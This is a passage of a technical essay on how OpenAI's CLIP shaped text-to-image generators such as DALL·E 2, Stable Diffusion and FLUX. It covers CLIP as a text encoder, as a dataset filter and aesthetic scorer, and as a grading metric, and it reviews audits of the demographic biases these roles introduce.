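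The GLIDE paper judged that releasing the model added little danger, because the same CLIP model produced pictures of roughly the same quality with a diffusion model that was already public. But testing GLIDE alone had not revealed what it could do with CLIP, and a model card for either one would have missed it too.

### DALL·E 2 draws from CLIP's vectors

Classifier-free guidance removed the need to run CLIP at every step, but CLIP remained useful as a source of vectors for the generator to work from. Crowson had trained diffusion models on CLIP's text vectors in 2021. OpenAI brought the approach to a wide audience with DALL·E 2. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) calls DALL·E 2's method unCLIP because it inverts CLIP's image encoder.

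Let y be the caption, x the picture and z the vector that CLIP's image encoder would give that picture. unCLIP splits the task into two:

$$P(x\mid y)=P(x,z\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

The first equality holds because the picture fully determines z, so adding z to the description changes nothing. The second is the chain rule of probability. The right-hand factor corresponds to the prior, a network that takes a caption and produces a CLIP image vector for a picture that would fit the caption. The other factor corresponds to the decoder, a diffusion model that draws a picture with approximately that vector. CLIP stays frozen while both networks train.

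The prior may look superfluous, since CLIP's text encoder already gives the caption a vector in the same space. Text vectors and image vectors don't occupy quite the same parts of that space, however. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues measured the difference with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures for which lower is better:

| What the decoder received | FID |
|---|---|
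| An image vector from the prior | 7.99 |
| A text vector, after training on text vectors | 9.16 |
| A text vector, after training on image vectors only | 16.55 |

A decoder trained on text vectors from the start came fairly close to the full system. People preferred the full system 57.0 per cent of the time for realism and 53.1 per cent for the match to the caption, with a margin of error of about three points. A builder with less computing power could reasonably leave the prior out.

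unCLIP's pictures were about as realistic as GLIDE's and matched captions somewhat less well, but people found them more diverse 70.5 per cent of the time. Strong guidance pushes GLIDE's pictures for one prompt towards the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In unCLIP, the vector z fixes the content before the decoder starts, so stronger guidance of the decoder doesn't make that content less varied.

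This arrangement also carries the limitations of CLIP's vectors into the generated images. Given the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", unCLIP mixed up the colours more often than GLIDE did. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vector does not explicitly record which property belongs to which object. When they encoded real pictures with CLIP and had the decoder redraw them, the redrawn pictures often swapped colours too. The decoder also received the caption through GLIDE's own text encoder, but this helped little.

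One kind of CLIP error did not carry over to the image generator. CLIP can classify a picture of an apple as an iPod if the apple has a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on it. In one picture that Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues tested, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.98 per cent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 per cent. The decoder, working from the same image vector, still drew apples and never an iPod. The vector evidently contained information about the apple that the classification did not show. This is only one unusual type of error, but it shows that CLIP's classification of a picture can be a poor guide to what a generator will draw from the same vector.

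DALL·E 2 did not use the publicly downloadable CLIP weights. For the experiments in the paper, OpenAI trained a larger CLIP on the original CLIP data and the DALL·E data combined, about 650 million images. The version of DALL·E 2 offered to the public was a separate model, trained for longer on a larger dataset that OpenAI had filtered for aesthetic quality and safety.

OpenAI had stated in CLIP's model card that it did not intend the CLIP dataset as the basis for any commercial or deployed model. The research version of DALL·E 2 used that dataset. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues describe the deployed version's data too briefly to tell whether it did too. OpenAI did publish a risk analysis of the DALL·E 2 preview, the sort of study the card requires of anyone who wants to deploy a model like CLIP. Few outsiders who built on the free weights had the staff to do the same.

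### Stable Diffusion takes the text encoder

Stable Diffusion, released with open weights in August 2022, is a latent diffusion model of the kind Rombach and colleagues had designed. Stable Diffusion 1 replaces their jointly trained text encoder with the pretrained one from CLIP ViT-L/14, which it keeps frozen. It doesn't use the prior or CLIP's image encoder. CLIP ViT-L/14 is the version that OpenAI had tested on FairFace with the added labels.

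The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a marker at each end. The encoder accepts 77 tokens, including the markers, so the software pads shorter prompts and usually cuts off longer ones. The encoder returns a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 77 positions.

When CLIP compares a text with a picture, it uses only the vector at the end marker, which summarises the whole text. Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors, which preserves more of the prompt than DALL·E 2's single image vector does. The vectors enter the denoiser through cross-attention. At a given layer, let $q_i$ be a vector that the denoiser computes for region i of the unfinished picture, and let $\tau_j$ be CLIP's vector for token j. The layer computes

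$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot W_K\tau_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{77}e^{q_i\cdot W_K\tau_l/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{77}a_{ij}\,W_V\tau_j$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is how much region i draws on token j, and each region's weights add up to one. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in $q_i$, keeps the exponents moderate. The layer adds the result $o_i$ to what the denoiser already has for that region. In a picture of a dog on a beach, the regions that are turning into the dog tend to give the token "dog" a large weight.

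The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are part of Stable Diffusion and were learned in training while CLIP's weights stayed fixed. They convert CLIP's vectors into a form the denoiser can use, and they work only with those vectors. A developer who later had doubts about CLIP could not simply swap in another encoder, because the denoiser was not trained on that encoder's vectors. It would need further training, which most people who download a generator cannot afford. Models derived from the original therefore tend to keep the same frozen encoder.

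Classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP. CLIP encodes both the user's caption and the empty caption, and the software amplifies the difference between the image model's predictions for the two.

### From CLIP to language models

CLIP suited an open project well. Its weights were free to download, under what nearly everyone took to be a permissive licence. Its text encoder had learned from captions of pictures, so its vectors already reflected how things look. The encoder was also small, with about 123 million parameters, compared with 1.2 billion in the text encoder OpenAI had trained for GLIDE.

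Later developers used other encoders alongside CLIP and then replaced it. T5, in the table below, is a Google language model trained only on text, and T5-XXL is its largest version. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures.

| Generator | Weights released | Text encoders | Includes OpenAI's CLIP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes |
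| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | No |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | June 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, T5-XXL | Yes |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14, T5-XXL | Yes |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | No |
| FLUX.2 | November 2025 | A Mistral vision-language model | No |
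| Z-Image | November 2025 | Qwen3, a language model | No |

Stable Diffusion 2 replaced OpenAI's CLIP weights with LAION's, and Stable Diffusion XL used OpenAI's again, alongside a larger OpenCLIP encoder. CLIP has a much smaller role in FLUX.1, from the German company Black Forest Labs. T5 supplies the vectors for the individual tokens, and CLIP adds one vector that summarises the prompt.

CLIP's limit of 77 tokens was one reason to use a different text encoder. It allows a few sentences at most, too little for a detailed description of a scene or the text of a poster. The first DALL·E accepted 256 tokens. Users of Stable Diffusion got round the limit by splitting long prompts into pieces, but CLIP then encodes each piece independently of the others.

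CLIP's poor handling of how words relate to one another was harder to work around, and its training probably explains much of this weakness. In training, CLIP had to find a picture's true caption among the 32,768 in a batch. If only one of those captions mentions cubes, the word "cube" is enough to identify it, and training doesn't reward also working out which cube is red. That would be necessary only if the batch contained a second caption with the colours swapped, which must have been rare. A language model is trained to predict or restore missing words, which depends more on keeping track of who does what to whom.

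The unCLIP results fit this explanation, but they come from a single vector per picture, and Stable Diffusion's 77 vectors may not lose as much information. The newer generators also differ from the older ones in size and training data, so the encoder may not explain all of their improvement.

*FLUX.2* (2025), a product announcement from Black Forest Labs, credits the generator's Mistral vision-language model with "real world knowledge and contextual understanding". The company offers no test there that isolates the encoder's effect. The Mistral model has 24 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as CLIP's text encoder, and the open-weight version of FLUX.2 has 32 billion. Few people could have run a 24-billion-parameter encoder on a home computer in 2022.

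### Was CLIP ever the default?

People often call CLIP the default text encoder of image generators, which is fair for open-weight models released between about 2022 and 2024 if "CLIP" includes OpenCLIP. Exceptions include DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α, both from 2023, which relied on T5.

The description never fit every image generator. Google's Imagen, announced in May 2022 shortly after DALL·E 2, used T5 rather than CLIP, a contrast that *Zero-Painter* (2024) draws. Midjourney, one of the most popular closed services, has not said which encoder it uses, and other companies disclose similarly little. By late 2025, the leading new open models also worked without CLIP.

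Older generators remain in circulation, and so does CLIP. On 23 August 2026, more than four and a half years after the ViT-L/14 weights were released, OpenAI's Hugging Face page for them showed 6,420,782 downloads in the preceding month. The page does not explain what counts as a download. The figure cannot be a count of people, since one automated system that fetches the files every time it starts can account for thousands of downloads.

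The figure also doesn't distinguish between purposes. Researchers use the same files to classify photographs, companies use them to sort product pictures, and some programs load only the text encoder for Stable Diffusion. The sample code at the top of the page is for classification. The figure may also miss a great deal of image generation, because many copies of Stable Diffusion include the CLIP text encoder. Someone who installs one of those copies uses CLIP without adding to OpenAI's count or opening the page where the card is.

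## Where else does CLIP judge images?

Stable Diffusion 2's text encoder contains no OpenAI weights, but an OpenAI model helped select the pictures that both the generator and its encoder learned from. LAION says it filtered LAION-5B with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and then trained the new OpenCLIP models on the result. In this role CLIP only scores pictures, so that someone can keep or reject them, and doesn't encode prompts for the generator. Developers have also used CLIP's scores to pick attractive images, flag unwanted ones, and grade or train generators.

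### The threshold for a training pair

LAION took its pairs of images and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Alt-text is the description a web page supplies for screen readers and for when an image fails to load. Much of it is vague or consists of keywords for search engines. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) report in *LAION-400M* that, for the first large dataset, they dropped duplicates, very short texts and very small files, and then every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. They say they chose that value "based on human inspections" but give no further detail.

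The thresholds for LAION-5B were lower. According to Beaumont, LAION set them at 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all others, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This filtering removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion pairs. LAION used the small ViT-B/32 throughout because OpenAI had not released the larger weights when the work began.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, showed how such a threshold can go wrong. They wrote two captions for a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a caption that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the same flag scored 0.31. LAION-400M's rule would have rejected the accurate caption and kept the demeaning one. With Barack Obama's official portrait, a factual caption scored below 0.3, while one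 that repeated the false claim that he was born in Kenya scored above it.

Both examples use hypothetical captions, not ones found on the web, and Birhane and colleagues describe them as corner cases that were easy to produce. The astronaut example also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "housewife", because the second caption mentions the smile and orange jumpsuit visible in the picture, which may have raised its score. The example still shows that a caption can be wrong about the main point and score higher than a correct one. Birhane and colleagues also found pictures in OpenAI's demonstration notebook whose reasonably accurate descriptions scored below 0.3.

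They quote the out-of-scope section of CLIP's model card and say "one might argue" that OpenAI never intended CLIP for this kind of filtering. The caution is justified, because LAION ran CLIP over web data to build a dataset, not inside a product, and it recommended LAION-5B for academic research only. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) are firmer, and count the use of CLIP to filter data for a deployed model as a deployed use of CLIP. On that reading, whether LAION's filtering was within the card's scope depended on what other people later did with the dataset.

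### Which pictures pass

Hong and colleagues also measured what a CLIP filter removes. They used DataComp, a competition in which teams filter the same pool of web data and compare the models trained on what remains. Following DataComp's procedure, they kept the 30 per cent of a pool of 12.8 million image-text pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. Their threshold was 0.243 using ViT-L/14, while DataComp's threshold for the same percentage was 0.281 using ViT-B/32, so a similarity value means little unless one knows which CLIP model produced it.

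The pool contains no information about who appears in the pictures. Hong and colleagues therefore inferred it from keywords in the text, from Amazon's face analysis service Rekognition, and from CLIP's own vectors, by checking which faces in a labelled database lay closest. Some of the pass rates, meaning the share of pairs that the filter kept, were:

| Pairs | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 30 |
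| Text in English | 48 |
| Text with "woman" or "women" | 61 |
| One face, closest to men in CLIP's vectors | 28 |
| One face, closest to women | 25 |
| One face, closest to Black men | 35 |
| One face, closest to Black women | 29 |

Pairs that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter much less often than pairs that mentioned other groups. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, Rekognition classified 42.1 per cent more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9 per cent more afterwards. Roughly 29 per cent of the images classified as male passed, against 25 per cent of those classified as female. This difference of 3.8 percentage points increased the ratio of men to women by about 15 per cent. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already smaller.

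The pattern does not hold for race. The filter removed Asian faces most often, then White, Latino and Black ones, although White faces made up 66.8 per cent of the images before filtering. If the filter simply favoured common groups, it should have removed White faces least often. The racial grouping relies on CLIP's own vectors, so it is a less independent check than Rekognition's.

Language made a larger difference. English texts made up 35.5 per cent of a sample of the pool, and 48 per cent of them passed the filter, which would raise their share to about 57 per cent of the filtered data. OpenAI had advised users to keep to English, but here CLIP scored texts in every language in the pool. Websites outside the West also had lower pass rates, and some of that gap remained when Hong and colleagues looked only at English text. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rates, perhaps because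 their sellers write literal captions so that buyers can find the pictures.

These figures don't prove that CLIP treats otherwise identical pairs differently. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt-text, and any filter for matching captions would then favour that group. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not train a generator to see whether the missing data affected its pictures. They did show that the filter, which DataComp chose for its effect on measures such as ImageNet accuracy, changes who is in the dataset.

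Later cleaning does not bring back the pictures that CLIP filtered out. After researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a subset of Re-LAION-5B with new, more orderly captions, but pictures that LAION had already rejected because of their old alt-text could not be recaptioned. CLIP-filtered data also remains the usual basis for open versions of CLIP. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, names the LAION datasets as the most common choice.

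### A score for good looks

A matching caption doesn't make a picture attractive, so LAION built a second filter on CLIP's vectors. People had rated AI-generated pictures in answer to the question of how much they liked each one on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION trained a linear model on 5,000 of these ratings to predict the number from the picture's CLIP vector. (LAION's project page gives 4,000.) The predicted rating of a picture x is

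$$a(x)=w\cdot f(x)+b$$

Here f(x) is the 768-number vector from the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. Training adjusts only w, another list of 768 numbers, and the constant b. CLIP itself stays frozen, so the predictor's output cannot depend on anything in a picture that CLIP's vector leaves out.

The list w can also be read as a direction in the space where CLIP places captions, and a picture scores well if its vector points that way. In effect, the predictor compares every picture with one vector that acts as a caption but wasn't made from text. LAION's search demo uses the same geometry when it adds an "aesthetic" vector to the user's query vector to find better-looking results.

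LAION used its first predictor to extract subsets of 8 million and 120 million images from LAION-5B. Thoukydidis and hlky (2023) report in *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE* that a later version was also trained on AVA, an existing collection of images with aesthetic ratings. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on images that had scored well. Willison (2022) describes in *31st August 2022* a searchable database of 12 million of these images, all from a subset with predicted ratings of 6 or more.

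*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines which images the predictor scores highly. LAION had used the predictor to select a dataset of about 1.2 billion images. This filtering disproportionately kept pictures whose captions mention women and removed those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. On about 330,000 artworks, the predictor gave its highest ratings to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. The paper attributes these patterns partly to the raters, who were mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. It suggests that the score would be better described as a measure of photorealism.

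*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of this predictor and three other scorers, also attributes their preferences to the fidelity of the picture rather than the group it shows. The two audits are compatible, because a score that favours polished photographs will change the mix of people in a dataset if such photographs show some people more often than others. The effect would then come from the web's pictures as much as from the predictor, and correcting the predictor for gender or race would not address its cause.

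### Flagging unwanted pictures

LAION also used CLIP to detect pornography and other unsuitable content. In LAION-400M, a CLIP-based tag marked fewer than 1 per cent of the images as "NSFW" (not safe for work). Birhane and colleagues doubted that figure. Among 34,516 pairs whose text contained "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, they found 11,782 with terms such as "porn" or "sex" in the text or web address. The tag marked 164 of these as NSFW and 9,327 as unlikely to be. Their search was crude, since one of the terms was "hot", which would also match "photo" if they matched parts of words. Still, they also found many explicit images by typing harmless words into LAION's search page.

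For LAION-5B, LAION trained a separate NSFW classifier on CLIP's vectors, and the classifier flagged 3 per cent of the images. LAION tagged potentially offensive images but left them in the dataset, so that each user could decide what to remove. It tried to remove illegal images, also using CLIP's vectors. Hong and colleagues report that a later investigation found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, some of which the classifier had not flagged.

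Stable Diffusion's first public release came with a safety checker that encodes each finished picture with CLIP ViT-L/14's image encoder and compares the result with a fixed set of vectors for unwanted concepts, mainly sexual ones. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a set threshold, the software withholds the picture. The release included the vectors but not the words behind them, so a developer could not simply read what the checker was meant to block.

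Of CLIP's roles in a generator, this one is most like OpenAI's own tests, because both compare a picture with a fixed list of concepts and use a threshold that affects the result. It is also a deployed use when a public service applies it to customers' pictures. The model card makes no exception for uses meant to prevent harm.

### Grading generators

Researchers who build a generator need to know whether its pictures match their prompts. Asking people is slow and expensive, so many use a formula from *CLIPScore* (2021):

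$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Here c is CLIP's vector for the text and v is its vector for the picture. The cosines usually lie between 0 and about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches them to roughly 0 to 1 without changing any ranking. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out that some papers report values around 0.75, while others skip the multiplication and report around 0.3 for essentially the same result. LAION's threshold of 0.28 for English pairs would be a CLIPScore of 0.70.

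CLIPScore began as a way to grade captions, where the picture is fixed and several texts compete. Grading a generator reverses this. The prompt is fixed, and the generator's grade is the average over the pictures that it produces. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, show why the average can penalise a generator for variety. Suppose that a share p of the pictures for "doctor" show men, and that pictures of men and women have average scores m and f. The generator's grade is

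$$S(p)=p\,m+(1-p)\,f$$

This is linear in p, so unless m and f are equal, a generator that draws only men or only women gets the highest grade, and an even mix gets a lower one.

To see whether m and f differ, Kuchlous and colleagues collected pictures of male and female doctors and nurses by hand from Google Images. They scored the whole collection against "doctor" and then against "nurse". The last column below is the average of the two before it.

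| Prompt | Pictures of men | Pictures of women | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.803 |

The pictures were the same for both prompts, so a general difference in quality between the pictures of men and women cannot explain why men score higher for one prompt and women for the other. Kuchlous and colleagues write that a generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5 per cent higher than a balanced one, but their figures give about 2.5 per cent. The larger number fits a comparison with a generator that draws only female doctors and only male nurses.

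An advantage of 2.5 per cent could still decide a close comparison between two generators. But the test covers only two occupations and a hand-picked set of pictures, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Kuchlous and colleagues also give a condition for a fair scorer: if its average error for each group is at most α, and the groups' pictures truly fit the prompt equally well, the groups' average scores can differ by at most 2α. If the pictures of men and women fit "nurse" equally well, the gap of 0.061 would mean an average error of at least 0.03 for one group or both. Applying the condition requires someone to establish how well the pictures fit, for instance by collecting human ratings for a fixed set.

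They also tested a remedy that scores each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeps the higher score. The grade then stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. But someone must first list the groups that matter for each prompt, which brings back the class design problem that OpenAI had described for classification.

### Scores as rewards

CLIP learned which texts accompany which pictures, and people often care about other things, such as whether a hand has five fingers. PickScore and HPS v2, two widely used preference scorers from 2023, therefore start from an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 model and continue its training on people's choices between generated pictures. PickScore's choices came from users of a web app, and those for HPS v2 from paid annotators. Training adjusts the model so that the formula below predicts which of two pictures, x₁ or x₂, a person will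 prefer for prompt y:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid y)=\frac{e^{\tau s(x_1,y)}}{e^{\tau s(x_1,y)}+e^{\tau s(x_2,y)}}$$

Here s is the model's similarity score and τ is a scaling factor. This is the softmax CLIP uses for classification, except that it compares two pictures with one text instead of several texts with one picture.

Developers use such scorers to rank finished pictures, as OpenAI used CLIP to rank DALL·E's, and increasingly to train generators. In reward-based training, the generator produces several pictures for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the software adjusts the generator's weights to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 training method, used PickScore as one of its rewards. OpenAI's researchers suspected that CLIP guidance could produce pictures that exploit CLIP's weaknesses. Reward-based training carries the same risk with its scorer,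 and the effect on the generator is permanent rather than limited to a single picture.

Vision-language models have replaced CLIP for part of this work. VQAScore, introduced in 2024, grades a picture by the probability that such a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. This suits prompts such as "a red cube on a blue cube", which CLIP handles badly. HPS v3, from 2025, replaces the CLIP model of its predecessor with a vision-language model from the Qwen family. The model that VQAScore's developers trained for the task, however, still used a CLIP image encoder.

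By 2026, vision-language models were the natural starting point for a new scorer, but CLIP-based scorers were still in use. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, from August 2026, includes LAION's aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPS v2 among its four subjects. CLIP-based scorers take little compute to run, which matters when training requires scores for many thousands of pictures, and researchers need them to compare their results with older papers. Replacing a scorer also doesn't change existing generators, which have already learned from their training data and rewards.

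A scorer's biases are harder to notice than a text encoder's mistakes. When an encoder mixes up the colours of two cubes, the user can see the error by comparing the picture with the prompt. But developers use a scorer to help decide what counts as a good picture, so a generator that moves towards the scorer's biases appears to improve. The biases towards photorealism and towards matching the word "doctor" with men more than women came from ratings and web captions. LAION did not set out to create the first, and nobody at OpenAI specified the second, but developers made them targets when they selected or trained for a higher score.

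## Did the biases the card flagged reach the generated images?

Audits since 2022 have repeatedly found that image generators built on CLIP produce stereotyped images. It is harder to establish whether CLIP is the cause, because a generator also learns from its own training images and captions, which come from the web, as CLIP's did, and contain many of the same stereotypes.

### Who appears when the prompt doesn't say

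In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. They used 3,150 prompts for photo portraits of people in 150 occupations, naming each occupation alone and with each of 20 adjectives that job advertisements tend to associate with men or women. Each system generated ten pictures per prompt. Another 2,040 pictures came from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, for a total of 96,540.

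For the published version, Luccioni and colleagues reduced the list to 146 occupations and compared the pictures with US labour statistics. To avoid assigning a gender or race to people who don't exist, they sorted the 2,040 pictures into 24 groups by appearance and noted which words were common in each group's prompts. They then placed each occupation picture in the group it most resembled. The table shows the percentage of pictures placed in groups where "woman" was a leading prompt word.

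| Occupations, by share of women in the US workforce | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched the workforce in the occupations with the fewest and the most women but under-represented women in between, while DALL·E 2 under-represented them throughout. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1 per cent of workers are Black, but only 16.8 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 4.5 per cent of DALL·E 2's fell into groups associated with the word "Black". These groups are a rough measure, since several mix pictures from prompts for different genders.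 But captions generated by a separate model put the three systems in the same order, with women making up 38, 33 and 20 per cent of gendered mentions, compared with 47 per cent of the workers.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used fewer prompts and examined Stable Diffusion's images more closely. They generated 100 images for each occupation or description. By their count, every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female, and 99 per cent of software developers were white, compared with 56 per cent of US software developers. The prompts "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with stereotypically Black features, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. The prompt "a white poor person" still produced mostly darker-skinned faces, some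 with blue eyes.

To classify the generated pictures, Bianchi and colleagues ran photographs of people with self-reported race and gender through CLIP's image encoder, averaged the vectors for each group, and assigned each generated picture to the group with the nearest average. This method is circular as a test of what CLIP contributes to a generator. If CLIP associates glasses and collared shirts with white people, its vector for a picture of a software developer may lie near the white average whatever the person's skin colour. The same association in the text encoder could also have influenced the picture, and the count cannot separate the two effects. The randomly chosen examples in the paper show almost only pale, masculine faces, so the pattern is not just a product of CLIP's classification, but the exact figure of 99 per cent is open to doubt. Luccioni and colleagues avoided the problem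 by using vectors from a different vision-language model, BLIP, to compare pictures.

### OpenAI's correction outside the encoder

In July 2022, OpenAI added a correction to DALL·E 2 for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI applied it "at the system level", in the software around the model, and did not explain how it worked. Luccioni and colleagues report that many people suspected that the software added words to the prompt.

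OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The figure comes from an internal evaluation, and the announcement doesn't give the number of users or the underlying rates, so the increase could have been from 2 to 24 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent.

Independent results conflict. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E's pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and genders, but other stereotypes persisted. The prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting" produced a visibly disabled person who appeared to be listening to someone else. Months after the correction, Luccioni and colleagues found DALL·E 2 the least diverse of the three systems they tested. They used the model through its programming interface and could not see what OpenAI did to their prompts, so the correction may not have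 applied there, or may have had little effect on prompts worded like theirs.

Such corrections also complicate later audits. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Cascade, DALL·E and Meta's Emu. Both models from the Stable Diffusion family still showed a noticeable gender bias, and Stable Diffusion XL drew only male surgeons. Emu's results were more balanced. DALL·E's bias now favoured women, and in one example every data scientist was female. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI was rewriting their prompts, and that Emu used information about the user when they ran it through WhatsApp. Their comparison therefore shows what customers see but reveals little about the underlying models. In early 2026, *FAIRT2V* reported the same defaults in video, where neutral prompts for occupations produced lopsided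 shares of men and women.

The main change since 2022 is that some companies now correct the result before the customer sees it. Someone who downloads an open generator gets the weights without OpenAI's correction and has to add a comparable one.

### Four places where a skew can enter

The text encoder is one candidate. Its vector for "nurse" may lie closer to its vector for "woman" than to its vector for "man". This doesn't necessarily skew the pictures, however. A denoiser that has learned its task perfectly produces pictures x with the probabilities

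$$p(x\mid\tau(y))$$

where τ(y) stands for the encoder's vectors for prompt y. If no two prompts have the same vectors, τ(y) identifies y, and these are simply the proportions in the training data for that caption. The position of "nurse" would then make no difference. It matters in practice because no denoiser has seen enough examples of every prompt. For an unfamiliar prompt, it has to rely on what it learned from captions with similar vectors, and the encoder determines which captions those are.

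The training pictures and captions are the most obvious possible source of bias. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, a generator that reproduces the patterns in its training data will draw mostly men. Filters can change the proportions before training starts, as Hong and colleagues showed for CLIP's similarity threshold. Luccioni and colleagues mention that OpenAI removed explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data and found that this made bias worse.

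Classifier-free guidance is a further possibility, because it exaggerates whatever the caption changes. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let $o_\varnothing$ be the odds of drawing a man with an empty caption, $o_c$ the odds with the caption and no guidance, and s the guidance strength. If the caption fits all men equally well and all women equally well, guidance ideally changes the odds to

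$$o_s=o_\varnothing\left(\frac{o_c}{o_\varnothing}\right)^{s}$$

Suppose that, before guidance is applied, men make up half of the people a generator draws without a caption and 60 per cent of those it draws with the caption "doctor". The caption raises the odds of drawing a man from 1 to 1.5. At a guidance strength of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 7.5, or about 21 to 1, so about 95 per cent of the people drawn are men. Real pictures vary in many other ways and real generators only approximate this formula, but the example shows that guidance could turn a small skew from any other source into a large one.

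### Comparing the data with the pictures

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, separately examined Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, CLIP and the generated images. For the training data, they collected 1.83 million images from LAION-5B matching prompts for over 150 occupations. They then generated 250 images per occupation and used a classifier trained on FairFace to estimate the share of women in both sets. The generated images were more skewed than the training data for 56 per cent of occupations, and about equally skewed or less skewed for 22 per cent each.

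For CLIP, they measured whether pictures of men lie closer than pictures of women to, for instance, pictures of science rather than art. With w as the vector of a person's picture and A and B as the two sets of topic pictures, the measure is

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The difference between the average s for men and for women, divided by the standard deviation, was 0.63 for science against art and 0.57 for engineering against caregiving. Both results were statistically significant and in the stereotypical direction.

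This confirms that CLIP has absorbed the stereotypes, but the test used CLIP's image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder to generate images. CLIP also affected the comparison between the training data and the generated images, because Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP similarity to choose the LAION images. If CLIP gives higher scores to images of male firefighters, the sample would contain a higher proportion of men than the training data as a whole. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that the change in bias is hard to attribute to a particular component.

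Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of the apparent increase came from how researchers made the comparison. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with 62 occupations, four prompts and 500 pictures per occupation and prompt. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, their measure of amplification is

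$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

For engineers, women appeared in 25 per cent of the training pictures and 10 per cent of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so A is 15 points. But captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68 per cent of the training pictures of women had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30 per cent of those of men. The prompts contained no gender words. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions also had none, 10 per cent showed women, the same share as in the generated set.

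The averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell in the same way as the comparison became fairer:

| Basis of the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

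The figure in the last row includes captions that state the person's gender, which the generator followed 98 per cent of the time. The figure for captions without gender words was 2.05.

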